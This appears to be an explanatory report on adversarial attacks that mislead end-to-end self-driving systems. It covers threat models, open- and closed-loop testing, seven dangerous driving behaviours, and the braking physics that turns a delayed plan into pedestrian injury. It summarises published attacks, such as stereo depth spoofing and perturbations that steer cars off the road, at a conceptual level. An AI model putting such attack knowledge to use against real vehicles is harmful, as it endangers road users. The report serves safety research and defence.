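# Safety risks when the perception of end-to-end self-driving systems is deliberately misled

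## What is an end-to-end driving system, and what does it mean to mislead one?

An end-to-end driving system uses one jointly trained model to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The planned path is a series of timed positions for the car over the next few seconds. Control commands set the steering, throttle and brake. The older design, the modular driving system, divides the same work among separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control. Both designs depend on sensor data, so someone who deliberately alters that data, for instance by changing a roadside object or disturbing a camera, may be able to make the car drive dangerously.

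Most research on such attacks has tested single components, such as the object detector. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests don't show how an altered image affects the driving, and calls the robustness of end-to-end systems "largely underexplored".

End-to-end driving is older than modern deep learning. An early neural network called ALVINN mapped road images to steering commands. By the time of *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the term meant treating everything from sensor input to steering and acceleration as a single machine learning task. The term has since broadened. Many current systems keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still counts them as end-to-end because training adjusts all their parts to improve the final driving behaviour.

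### One camera image, two routes to the brake

Suppose the front camera of the ego vehicle (the vehicle the system is driving) records a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 30 metres ahead. In a modular system, the perception component detects the pedestrian and adds an entry to a list of objects, with a type, a position and a speed calculated from earlier images. The prediction component uses this list to estimate that the pedestrian will be in the lane in two seconds. The planning component then produces a path along which the vehicle slows and stops short of that point, and the control component converts the path into steering, throttle and brake values. The cycle repeats with the next image.

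In an end-to-end system, the first layers of a neural network convert the same image into features, which are long arrays of numbers with no meaning assigned by engineers. Later layers combine the features with the car's speed and the route instruction. Some networks then output steering and pedal values directly. More often, at least in research, the network outputs a planned path, and a small controller works out the steering, throttle and brake needed to follow it. Guan and colleagues say paths are preferred partly because engineers can check them for collisions and road boundaries, which is hard to do with a steering value alone. No step in this process has to label anything "pedestrian". The car brakes because human or simulated drivers braked in similar scenes in the training data.

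Only some end-to-end systems produce a list of objects. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) separates methods that skip perception and prediction as explicit steps from methods that learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks. Guan and colleagues add a distinction that matters for safety checks. A side task may be used only during training, so that the deployed system outputs only a path, or its results may stay visible while the car drives. Even when the results are visible, the planning layers may use the features and bypass the list, so an engineer could find a pedestrian correctly listed while the planned path runs through the pedestrian's position.

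Errors are harder to trace in an end-to-end system than in a modular one. With a modular system, an engineer can compare the object list with the recording and see at which stage a pedestrian disappeared. With an end-to-end system, the engineer may have only the path to examine, and in most scenes many different paths would be acceptable. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company used to prefer a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla gave up that approach because writing human judgement into explicit rules proved too difficult.

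The missing outputs also weaken several published attack detectors, which look for inconsistencies in bounding boxes, the rectangles that a perception component draws around objects. Sahu and colleagues describe such boxes as unavailable in end-to-end pipelines. This is true wherever the developer drops the side tasks after training, but some end-to-end systems do produce them.

The modular design is not necessarily safer. Its interfaces discard information, and Guan and colleagues note that developers often tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. If an attacker causes the perception component to miss the pedestrian, the planner may have no other trace of that person. An end-to-end network might retain some trace in its features, or it might respond to the same altered image in an unexpected way. Only tests can show which design is easier to mislead.

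### The systems under test

Much of the test evidence comes from a few systems. DAVE-2, which the chip company Nvidia demonstrated in 2016, used a network named PilotNet to turn front-camera images into steering commands on real roads. TransFuser (2021) combines camera images with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and outputs a path. InterFuser also combines several sensors, but it adds constraints meant to keep the driving safe and intermediate outputs that people can read. UniAD (2023) detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movement inside one network, and trains all these tasks to improve the final plan. VAD (2023) represents lanes and road users as sets of lines and points, which takes less computation than a dense grid. Openpilot, from the company comma.ai, is open-source driver-assistance software that owners install in ordinary cars.

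Vision-language-action models are a newer family of systems that take images and text and output driving actions or a path, often with written reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists linking that reasoning to continuous control of the car as an unsolved problem. These models are also very large for an on-board computer. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and developers shrink it to roughly 2 billion for use in a vehicle, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit from 日経ビジネス電子版 Special.

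### What counts as misleading the system

A perturbation is any change to what the sensors deliver. Rain, low sun and a dirty lens all cause natural perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody chooses in order to make the system err. Sahu and colleagues write the driving system as a function $A$ that turns the sensor input $x_t$ at time $t$ into an output $y_t$ made up of steering, throttle and brake. The attack is a second function, $\Psi$, that acts on the input first:

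$$y_t^{\text{adv}} = A(\Psi(x_t))$$

The attacker gives $A$ false input but does not change the software itself. This differs from ordinary car hacking, in which an intruder takes over the controls or changes the code. $\Psi$ need not alter the data from every sensor. In the experiments of Sahu and colleagues, it alters only the camera images, while lidar, radar and the other instruments keep delivering correct data. Their attacks are untargeted, meaning that any disruption of normal driving counts as success; a targeted attack would aim to cause one particular wrong action.

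A component-level error is a wrong output from one part of the system, such as a missed stop sign in a single image. A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle does on the road, such as a collision or a traffic violation. Many component-level errors have no system-level effect, and much of the disagreement about how serious these attacks are is over how often such errors change what the vehicle does.

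Adversarial perturbations can enter through the scene, the sensor or the digital image. An attacker can change or add a physical object in the scene, which the camera then records accurately. This requires no access to the car, but the effect has to persist as distance, angle and light change during the car's approach. An attacker can also interfere with the sensor hardware. Published attacks have used sound waves to blur a camera's picture and electromagnetic interference to distort it. Finally, an attacker can alter the digital image after the camera records it and before the model receives it.

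Digital changes are the easiest to study because the researcher only has to edit numbers in a file. To make them on a real car, an attacker would need access to the data passing between the camera and the computer, and someone with that access might well have simpler ways to cause a crash. A purely digital result is therefore good evidence that a model is sensitive to certain changes, but much weaker evidence that anyone could exploit that sensitivity in traffic.

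### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and trained parameters, and can calculate how changing the input shifts the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Some black-box attackers can still feed inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Others cannot, and have to rely on transfer, which means preparing the perturbation on a different model and hoping the target makes the same mistake. Sahu and colleagues assume this last, most restricted kind of attacker. They criticise earlier studies of end-to-end driving for assuming white-box access, which they call unrealistic.

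The criticism is fair for a commercial model that its maker keeps secret. It is weaker for openpilot, whose code and trained models are public. Secrecy is also weak protection, since models can leak and people can get hold of cars and take them apart. White-box tests are also useful to developers who want to know how bad things could get. Some attacks, such as blurring a camera, require no knowledge of the model. The attacker's knowledge is therefore a poor measure of realism on its own. A white-box attack that alters the scene around the car may be more plausible than a black-box attack that needs a cable inside it.

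### Recorded drives and live ones

Tests of these systems can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test runs the system on recorded data, so its outputs do not change what it receives next. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a 2026 post by the robotaxi company Waymo, compares this to "stepping into a video replay", in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator or on a real road or track, and each action changes its next input.

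The usual measure in open-loop tests is path displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and a set of reference positions:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - q_t\rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the planned position at time step $t$, $q_t$ is the reference position at the same step, and $T$ is the number of steps. The reference is normally the recorded path of a human driver. An attack study can instead use the system's plan from the unaltered image, in which case $D$ measures how far the perturbation moved the plan.

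Displacement is easy to compute but can be misread, because a larger error isn't always more dangerous. Suppose the human driver in the pedestrian example stopped one metre short. An otherwise identical plan that ends a metre and a half further on has a small error but hits the pedestrian, while a plan that stops ten metres early has a large error and harms nobody. Guan and colleagues object more generally that a recorded path is only one driver's solution on one occasion, and that it may no longer be a sensible target once the car has drifted from it.

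They also warn that a model can take shortcuts, scoring well on recorded data by relying on the car's own speed and the route signal while making little use of the images. In research on attacks, such a model could appear robust to altered images only because it barely uses its cameras.

Open-loop results can overstate or understate the danger of an attack. One bad image may shift a plan by two metres, but if the next image is clean, the plan recovers before the car has moved far. In the simulations of Sahu and colleagues, a time step lasts 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 centimetres. But a slight error repeated over many steps can carry the car into positions that are rare in its training data, where further errors become more likely. Only a closed-loop test captures this build-up of errors, typically with a driving score that combines route completion with penalties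 for collisions and violations. Closed-loop simulation is therefore better evidence about crashes, although the simulated world differs from the real one, results vary from run to run, and the tests require a lot of computing.

### Who drives this way in late 2026

The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver constantly supervises. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is meant for) and brings the car to safety by itself when something goes wrong. If a Level 4 system is misled, there is no supervising driver who might notice, as there is at Level 2.

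Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. Tesla's widely used FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 product, and the company's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it requires active driver supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Citing Tesla's third-quarter results, 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that the product had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September and was available in nine EU countries. Openpilot also leaves the driver responsible for supervision.

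Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi. In July the company listed a safety driver for the San Francisco Bay Area and "Ramping Unsupervised" for Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, so it is unclear what share of rides in those six cities had no supervisor. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. By the end of September the service had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres, according to 苏. Rides in which the car does all the driving and handles its own failures are Level 4 operation by an end-to-end system that relies on cameras alone.

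Waymo's system, which carries passengers at Level 4 without a driver, is hard to classify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains end to end but that also outputs explicit objects and road elements, with a separate on-board layer that checks each planned path. "Largely end-to-end" seems a reasonable label, although Waymo contrasts its design with pure end-to-end systems, which it told Axios do not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo's system uses lidar and radar as well as cameras.

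California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counts 15 US cities with Waymo service, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas, five of which had included freeways.

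## What dangerous driving can a misled system produce?

A misled driving system can cause harm in seven ways. The vehicle may leave its lane or the road, fail to brake or yield, brake without cause, drive at the wrong speed, ignore a sign or signal, turn the wrong way, or stop and block traffic. Software faults and bad weather can cause the same behaviour, but Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Too Afraid to Drive* that an attacker who can trigger an error can do so more often, and in places where it causes more damage.

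Most of these behaviours start with a misperception. An end-to-end system does not have to label objects, so misperception here means that the altered input makes the system drive in a way that would suit a different scene, such as a clear road or a bend to the left.

### What published attacks have made vehicles do

In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2025) classified published attacks. A database search covering January 2017 to January 2024 returned 9,748 papers. They filtered these by venue, title and abstract, followed up references, read the remaining 50 papers in full and kept 21. They included only studies that attacked a deep learning model and reported what the vehicle then did, which excluded studies that only ran a model on recorded images and attacks that only blinded a sensor.

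The taxonomy has four classes of system-level result: the vehicle crashes into another vehicle, an object or a pedestrian; it loses its path and enters another lane or leaves the road; it speeds up, slows down or brakes suddenly; or it ignores a stop sign or traffic light. The classes overlap because a crash is a consequence, while the other three are behaviours. A car that runs off the road into a wall belongs in two classes. Separating behaviour from consequence is useful because the behaviour largely determines who is in danger. For example, failing to brake endangers people in front of the car, and braking without cause endangers those behind it.

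Seven of the 21 papers tested attacks on end-to-end models, six involving cars and one involving a drone. All six car studies report that the car left its intended path, and one also reports that the car ignored traffic lights. The taxonomy lists a simulator as the test platform for all six. Only two of the 21 studies used real cars, and both tested attacks on perception components of driver-assistance products. Only one of the 21 papers reports collisions with pedestrians, and it tested an attack on a modular system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that pedestrians may be difficult to target.

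The taxonomy can't show how often attacks succeed, because it includes only papers that reported a failure on the road. It is also becoming outdated, since none of the six end-to-end car studies tested UniAD, VAD or a vision-language-action model.

### Leaving the lane or the road

A car leaves its lane when the system misjudges where the lane runs or how sharply the road bends, even if no object is involved. In a network that outputs steering directly, a lasting shift in one number is enough to cause this. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that most attacks on the steering angle sent the vehicle off its path, sometimes into a wall or another roadside object. In one of the studies they cover, a simulated car using openpilot's lane centring drove off the road, hit kerbs and obstacles, and collided with oncoming traffic.

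Who is at risk depends on which way the car drifts. A drift towards the edge of the road endangers the occupants and anyone walking or cycling there, while a drift towards the centre endangers the occupants and people in oncoming vehicles or, on a motorway, in the next lane. High speed, narrow lanes and bends increase the danger. In a bend, the car will leave its lane if it just keeps going straight. The same error may do no harm on an empty road with a wide shoulder. A supervising driver can steer the car back, but may have only a second or two to do it.

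This behaviour has the most evidence from attacks on end-to-end cars, partly because of the choice of test systems. Two of the six studies used DAVE-2, which controls only the steering, or an extension of it. Testing a steering-only network can't reveal a failure to brake, so the pattern in the literature is weak evidence of which error a modern system is most likely to make.

### Failing to brake or yield

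A misled system can plan a path through space that someone occupies if it misses a road user, places them too far away, or wrongly predicts that they will move out of the car's way. Pedestrians and cyclists are the most vulnerable because they have no vehicle around them. At a junction, people in crossing vehicles are also at risk, and at higher speeds so are the car's own occupants.

The most detailed figures on which errors lead to collisions come from a study of faults, not of attacks. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights. In about half of the runs, they corrupted the information that passed from perception to the car's controller. The controller looked for a gap in the cross traffic and adjusted throttle and brake to reach it. The effect on the odds of a collision,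 compared with normal runs, was as follows:

| Error in what the controller received | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the field of view is blank | 4.9 times |
| Objects appear in the wrong direction | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |

A sixth error, a shift in an object's position, had no statistically significant effect on collisions but reduced the distance between vehicles. Persistent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9, and intermittent ones by 2.3. The odds rose about sixfold when the controller received false information about the first vehicle in the cross traffic, but fell to about a quarter of the normal value when the error concerned the third.

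Only about one in a hundred normal crossings ended in a collision, so even after a fivefold increase, most crossings had none. The study also used a single junction and a simple rule-based controller. An end-to-end system may have no list of detected vehicles for one to go missing from, so the ranking is at best a rough guide to what would happen with such a system. Still, false objects more than doubled the odds of a crash, so they seem to be more than a nuisance.

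Deliberately falsified data has caused similar collisions at low speed. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes simulated attacks on vehicles that share their perception data with one another. In two cases, the car hit an obstacle in its lane that it had failed to detect, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h. In another, the car detected the obstacle and braked with a comfortable margin. These were not end-to-end systems, and the attack made an unsafe outcome more likely but did not guarantee one.

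A supervising driver offers only limited protection. Nascimento and colleagues note that people who monitor automation tend to lose vigilance and respond late. A driver who expects the car to brake may also wait to see whether it will. Fog and glare make this worse because they affect the driver's view as well as the cameras. This kind of failure can also occur without an attack. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, examines a failure by Tesla cars to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

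### Braking without cause

A system may brake hard because it registers an obstacle that does not exist, or because it judges a real one to be closer than it is. Stereo cameras, which work out distance from the differences between the images from two side-by-side lenses, can be made to produce the second error. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (September 2026) tested two commercial stereo cameras, two conventional matching algorithms, three deep learning models and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. On one of the commercial cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

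Misjudging the distance to an obstacle is dangerous in either direction. If the obstacle seems farther away than it is, the car may brake too late. At 40 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, so an error of that size could use up most of the time available to react. If the obstacle seems closer than it is, the car may brake unnecessarily. In a real driving setting, researchers used a brief disturbance to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. They also showed in simulation that the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h. These tests do not establish how often such braking would end in a collision.

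Existing defences did not work. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose one that uses similarity scores, which measure how well parts of the stereo camera's two images match, to detect and suppress implausible depth estimates. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, conventional algorithms can be defended with a software change that prevents the system from selecting a wrong distance, while AI models need to be modified themselves. The team tested its approach in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says the same depth errors can also arise naturally. If so, the defence would be useful even without attacks.

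The study tested distance estimation and its effect on braking, so it is not direct evidence about end-to-end driving. Some end-to-end networks learn depth estimation as a side task, so it would be reasonable to test them for the same weakness.

Needless braking is most dangerous for the people behind the car. Rampazzi told the university that a sudden hard brake "could create a hazard for vehicles following behind it". Short gaps, high speed and a wet road all increase the danger. A motorcyclist who runs into the back of a car is likely to be hurt more badly than the people inside it. Milder braking may cause no trouble. In one simulation in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a false report of a vehicle cutting in slowed the car from at least 22 km/h to 18 km/h on a clear road.

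How dangerous this is in practice is debatable. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla cars, about which it had received 1,182 complaints. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. It identifies no collisions and cites "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but adds that closing the inquiry does not rule out a defect. By contrast, TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns cars that had stopped completely on freeways before the impacts.

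These accounts are compatible. The cars in the NHTSA inquiry slowed but did not stop, and the drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A driverless taxi has no driver to do that, so the regulator's reassuring conclusion applies only to supervised cars.

### Driving at the wrong speed

A misled system may misread a speed limit, miss the start of a school zone or overestimate the gap to the car in front. It may fail to detect a slower vehicle ahead and accelerate towards it. Two studies in the taxonomy report unsafe acceleration that ended in a collision, both using modular systems in simulation. There is little comparable evidence for end-to-end cars.

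Driving too fast endangers almost everyone nearby, especially children near a school. It also makes other errors more serious because it leaves less time to correct them and makes any impact harder. Driving too slowly is less obviously dangerous. In town it is mostly an annoyance, but on a motorway it endangers the car's occupants and the drivers who come up behind them.

A supervising driver usually has longer to correct a wrong speed than a sudden swerve, but a wrong speed is easier to overlook, especially if the surrounding traffic is also speeding. In a driverless car, passengers may notice the speed but be unable to change it. Speeding may also occur without an attack. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the regulator is reviewing a petition alleging that vehicles in a fleet of about 1,000 speed in active school zones.

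### Ignoring a sign or signal

If a misled system misses a stop sign or treats a red light as green, the car enters the junction while pedestrians and vehicles from the side may be crossing on the assumption that it will stop. The violation causes no immediate harm if the junction is empty. If others are crossing, buildings or parked vehicles that block their view make it harder for them to react.

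One of the end-to-end car studies in the taxonomy reports ignored traffic lights. Other studies in the set made simulated modular systems run stop signs and red lights. In the red-light study, the vehicle also did the opposite, making an emergency stop and staying where it was. A misread signal can therefore endanger traffic behind the vehicle as well as cross traffic.

Supervision helps if the driver has noticed the signal and is ready to brake, which is more likely when the car approaches at speed than when it unexpectedly sets off from a standstill. Cars have set off unexpectedly without any attack. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes red-light crashes in which at least some of the cars had first stopped completely. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reports the death of an 82-year-old in New Jersey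 while the car's driver assistance was active.

### Turning the wrong way

A wrong turn is dangerous when it takes the car into an oncoming lane, the wrong way down a one-way street, or onto a divided highway through an exit. Otherwise, it may only cause a detour. The system may make a dangerous turn because it misread lane markings or a no-entry sign, or because it responded as though the road curved the other way.

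One of the six end-to-end car studies made a simulated car steer the wrong way at turns and intersections, and the car then entered another lane or left the road and hit walls. This result overlaps with the evidence on lane departure, but the two errors differ partly in how long they last. A car that drifts across the centre line may return within seconds, but one that has turned into the wrong carriageway may keep going because its new lane looks normal apart from the direction of traffic.

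A wrong-way turn most endangers people in oncoming vehicles and in the misled car itself. The speeds of both vehicles add up in a head-on collision, so this error is most dangerous on fast roads. Darkness or a hilltop leaves oncoming drivers less time to see the car. A supervising driver who knows the road may stop the turn before it is complete. The NHTSA document on traffic violations includes complaints about attempted wrong-way turns, and about lane changes into oncoming traffic with "little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene".

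### Stopping and blocking traffic

A car that stops in a live lane is an obstacle, even though stopping is part of the minimal risk manoeuvre, the fallback action a system takes when it can no longer drive safely. Someone who can make a car stop there may therefore do harm without causing it to hit anything.

Wan and colleagues looked for overly cautious planning decisions. They tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, in eight types of driving scenario and found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven by making it stop permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. In case studies that used simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles, a car stopped permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty intersection. In another case, it gave up a lane change it needed to make.

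These flaws were in the planners, which had correct information about their surroundings but treated something harmless as a reason to stop. The researchers expect the problem to be common, since a single fatal crash can lead to lawsuits and a suspension of the business, which gives companies strong reasons to make their cars cautious. A misperception, such as an obstacle that does not exist, could presumably also make a car stop needlessly. In the taxonomy, attacks with false obstacles did make modular systems freeze.

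The danger depends heavily on where the car stops. Wan and colleagues mention emergency braking on a highway exit ramp, where following drivers have little room, and a blocked road that other drivers can only get past by using the oncoming lane. The blocked road endangers people who may have been nowhere near the car when it made its mistake, and it can also delay an ambulance or a fire engine. In a car park, a stopped car mainly causes delay.

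A driver can usually end a needless stop by taking over. A driverless car may have to wait for a remote operator or a recovery team, and remote help doesn't always work. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking the road. It called for remote assistance twice, which made the situation worse, and the delay lasted more than ten minutes.

All three planners used hand-written rules. An end-to-end system learns from examples when to stop, so it will not have their specific flaws. But a model trained to avoid collisions may well learn to be overcautious too. A driving system that stops whenever it is unsure is not necessarily safe against attack.

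### How the behaviours compare

The last column below covers deliberate attacks. Incidents without an attacker show that a behaviour can occur on real roads, but not that someone could cause it at will.

| Behaviour | Immediate danger | People most exposed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its lane or the road | Head-on or sideways collision; impact with a roadside object | Occupants, oncoming drivers, people at the roadside | Moderate: six end-to-end car studies, all in simulation |
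| Fails to brake or yield | Collision with a road user ahead or crossing | Pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles | Moderate for modular systems, mostly in simulation; weak for end-to-end cars |
| Brakes without cause | Rear-end collision | Following drivers, motorcyclists, occupants | Good for the braking itself, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues triggered in a real driving setting; weak for resulting crashes |
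| Drives at the wrong speed | Less time to react and a harder impact | Pedestrians, children near schools, nearby drivers | Weak for end-to-end cars; some simulated collisions with modular systems |
| Ignores a sign or signal | Side impact; collision on a pedestrian crossing | Cross traffic, pedestrians | Moderate for modular systems in simulation; one end-to-end car study |
| Turns the wrong way | Head-on collision | Oncoming drivers, occupants | Weak: one end-to-end car study in simulation |
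| Stops and blocks traffic | Rear-end collision; risky overtaking; delayed emergency vehicles | Following and oncoming drivers, people waiting for help | Good for the rule-based planners that Wan and colleagues tested; weak for end-to-end cars |

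## How does a wrong planned path become a crash?

A wrong planned path leads to a crash only if the car follows it long enough to reach a person, a vehicle or something solid. Whether that happens depends on how long the error lasts, how fast the car is going, how well its tyres grip and how much space surrounds it. The physics is the same whether the error comes from an attacker, low sun or a gap in the training data.

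### From the image to the road

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that repeats the cycle from camera image to planned path to steering and acceleration. After each cycle, a vehicle model calculates where the car will be next, and the simulator generates new images from that position. On a real road, the physical car and its cameras replace the vehicle model and the image generator.

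An altered image affects the car's motion only through the plan, which the controller follows whether or not it is correct. But the car acts on only a small part of each plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that computes a series of commands from the path, applies the first and then receives a new plan. In the two simulators used in the paper, a new plan arrives every 0.25 or 0.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.5 or 1.4 metres in that time, so a single bad plan matters mainly when the car has almost no room left.

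The controller and the car can also shrink or enlarge an error. A car cannot jump sideways, so a brief kink in the plan may almost disappear before it reaches the wheels. But a plan that looks reasonable as a set of points may be hard to drive. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the positions planned by a model called VaVAM broke at least one limit on acceleration, turning rate or how abruptly these change, as did 16% of UniAD's. Smoothing the middle of each plan without moving its end point changed the average distance from the human driver's path by only about three centimetres, but it raised VaVAM's closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 and UniAD's from 27.8 to 37.3. Plans that change erratically from one moment to the next can also destabilise the control commands, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026).

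The last step before a crash is a conflict with another road user, which happens only if both need the same space at the same time. The other road user may brake or swerve in time to prevent the crash, or may have no chance to.

### How feedback corrects an error or enlarges it

Each new image shows the result of the car's last movement. If the car has drifted to the left, the lane lines appear further to the right, and a well-trained system steers back. This feedback can also increase the drift if the car reaches a position that its training data barely cover.

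Both things happened in the simulations in *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested driving models on ordinary turns with no attacker. In one of its three simulators, *LaWanle* started each turn from eight slightly different states, with the car up to half a metre to one side, 3° off in heading, or 1 m/s too fast or too slow. The models corrected these offsets well on the approach. The heading and speed errors were gone by 10 metres before the junction, and between half and four-fifths of the sideways error was gone by the entry.

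Inside the junction, the models corrected too little. When the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entry, three models failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was towards one side, which differed between models. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs, but that shift is too small to show much about larger sideways errors. The researchers also repeated 71 failed turns with each plan rotated to correct the car's heading error. Of these, 36 then succeeded, compared with only three when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction. This is good evidence that uncorrected heading errors caused many of the failures.

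The usual explanation is compounding error, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a system learns by imitating a human driver and makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as it stays in situations the human also met. Over $T$ steps, one might expect about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. But a mistake can put the car where the human never was, such as halfway through a turn and pointing at the kerb. The training data offer no guidance there, so in the worst case every remaining step is a mistake as well. One early error can then cost up to $T$ steps, which gives the bound

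$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total cost of the learned driving and $J(\pi^*)$ is the total cost of the human's. With 100 steps and an error probability of one in ten thousand, $T\epsilon$ is 0.01 but $T^2\epsilon$ is 1. Real systems need not do this badly. The straight approaches in the LaWanle tests show that a model can recover from small errors quite reliably.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, and these examples go into the next round of training. If the learner makes few errors in the states it reaches, and the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to $T$. Gao and colleagues applied this method to openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not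 designed for turns at junctions. In one simulator, the original model passed 19% of turns. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%, and a further stage that included the model's own driving raised it to 76%.

They also pushed the car off its path and trained the model to steer back. The retrained model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained for equally long without the new examples. But it got no better at turns without a push. Learning to recover from one kind of error does not guarantee recovery from another, which is a reason for caution about any claim that a system can recover from attacks in general.

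Feedback can correct an error only if the new images are accurate enough to show it. They usually are after a brief disturbance, but while a perturbation lasts, they may be misleading too. *WIP* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) traced a deliberately induced perception error through openpilot's lane-centring function in simulation and measured a sideways deviation of more than a metre. In some runs the car left the road, and in others it returned to its lane. The runs in which it returned were still dangerous, because a deviation of that size took the car into the opposite lane.

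### Braking too late

A car's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it needs to brake:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the response time and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car that responds in 0.5 seconds covers 6.9 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 m/s², which requires a dry road and good tyres, takes another 13.8 metres. The total is about 21 metres, so the car stops about 4 metres short of an obstacle that was 25 metres away.

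Now suppose an error in the plan delays braking by 0.7 seconds. The car travels another 9.7 metres at full speed, which leaves only 8.3 metres for braking. The impact speed $v_i$ depends on this remaining distance $s$:

$$v_i = \sqrt{v^2 - 2as}$$

The result is 8.7 m/s, or about 31 km/h. The car has braked for 60% of the distance it needed to stop but still has 63% of its speed. Brakes remove the same amount of energy with each metre. Because energy depends on the square of the speed, most of the speed comes off in the last few metres, which are the metres lost to a delay.

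The same delay can also be harmless. If the obstacle is 35 metres away, the car still stops after about 30 metres. At 30 km/h, it needs only 15 metres, even with the delay. But on a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h hits the obstacle at 25 km/h even if the system makes no mistake.

### What the impact speed means for a pedestrian

If the obstacle is a person, hitting them at 31 km/h could injure them seriously but usually would not kill them. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimated the risk from 202 US crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. The records contained too many severe cases, so the researchers weighted the data to match national figures. They found that the risk of a serious or fatal injury reaches 10% at an impact speed of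 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of death reaches 10% at about 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

The table applies their formula to the braking example, using average values for the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front end.

| Extra delay before braking | Speed at impact | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops about 4 m short | None |
| 0.5 s | 22 km/h | About 9% |
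| 0.7 s | 31 km/h | About 18% |
| 1.0 s | 42 km/h | About 37% |
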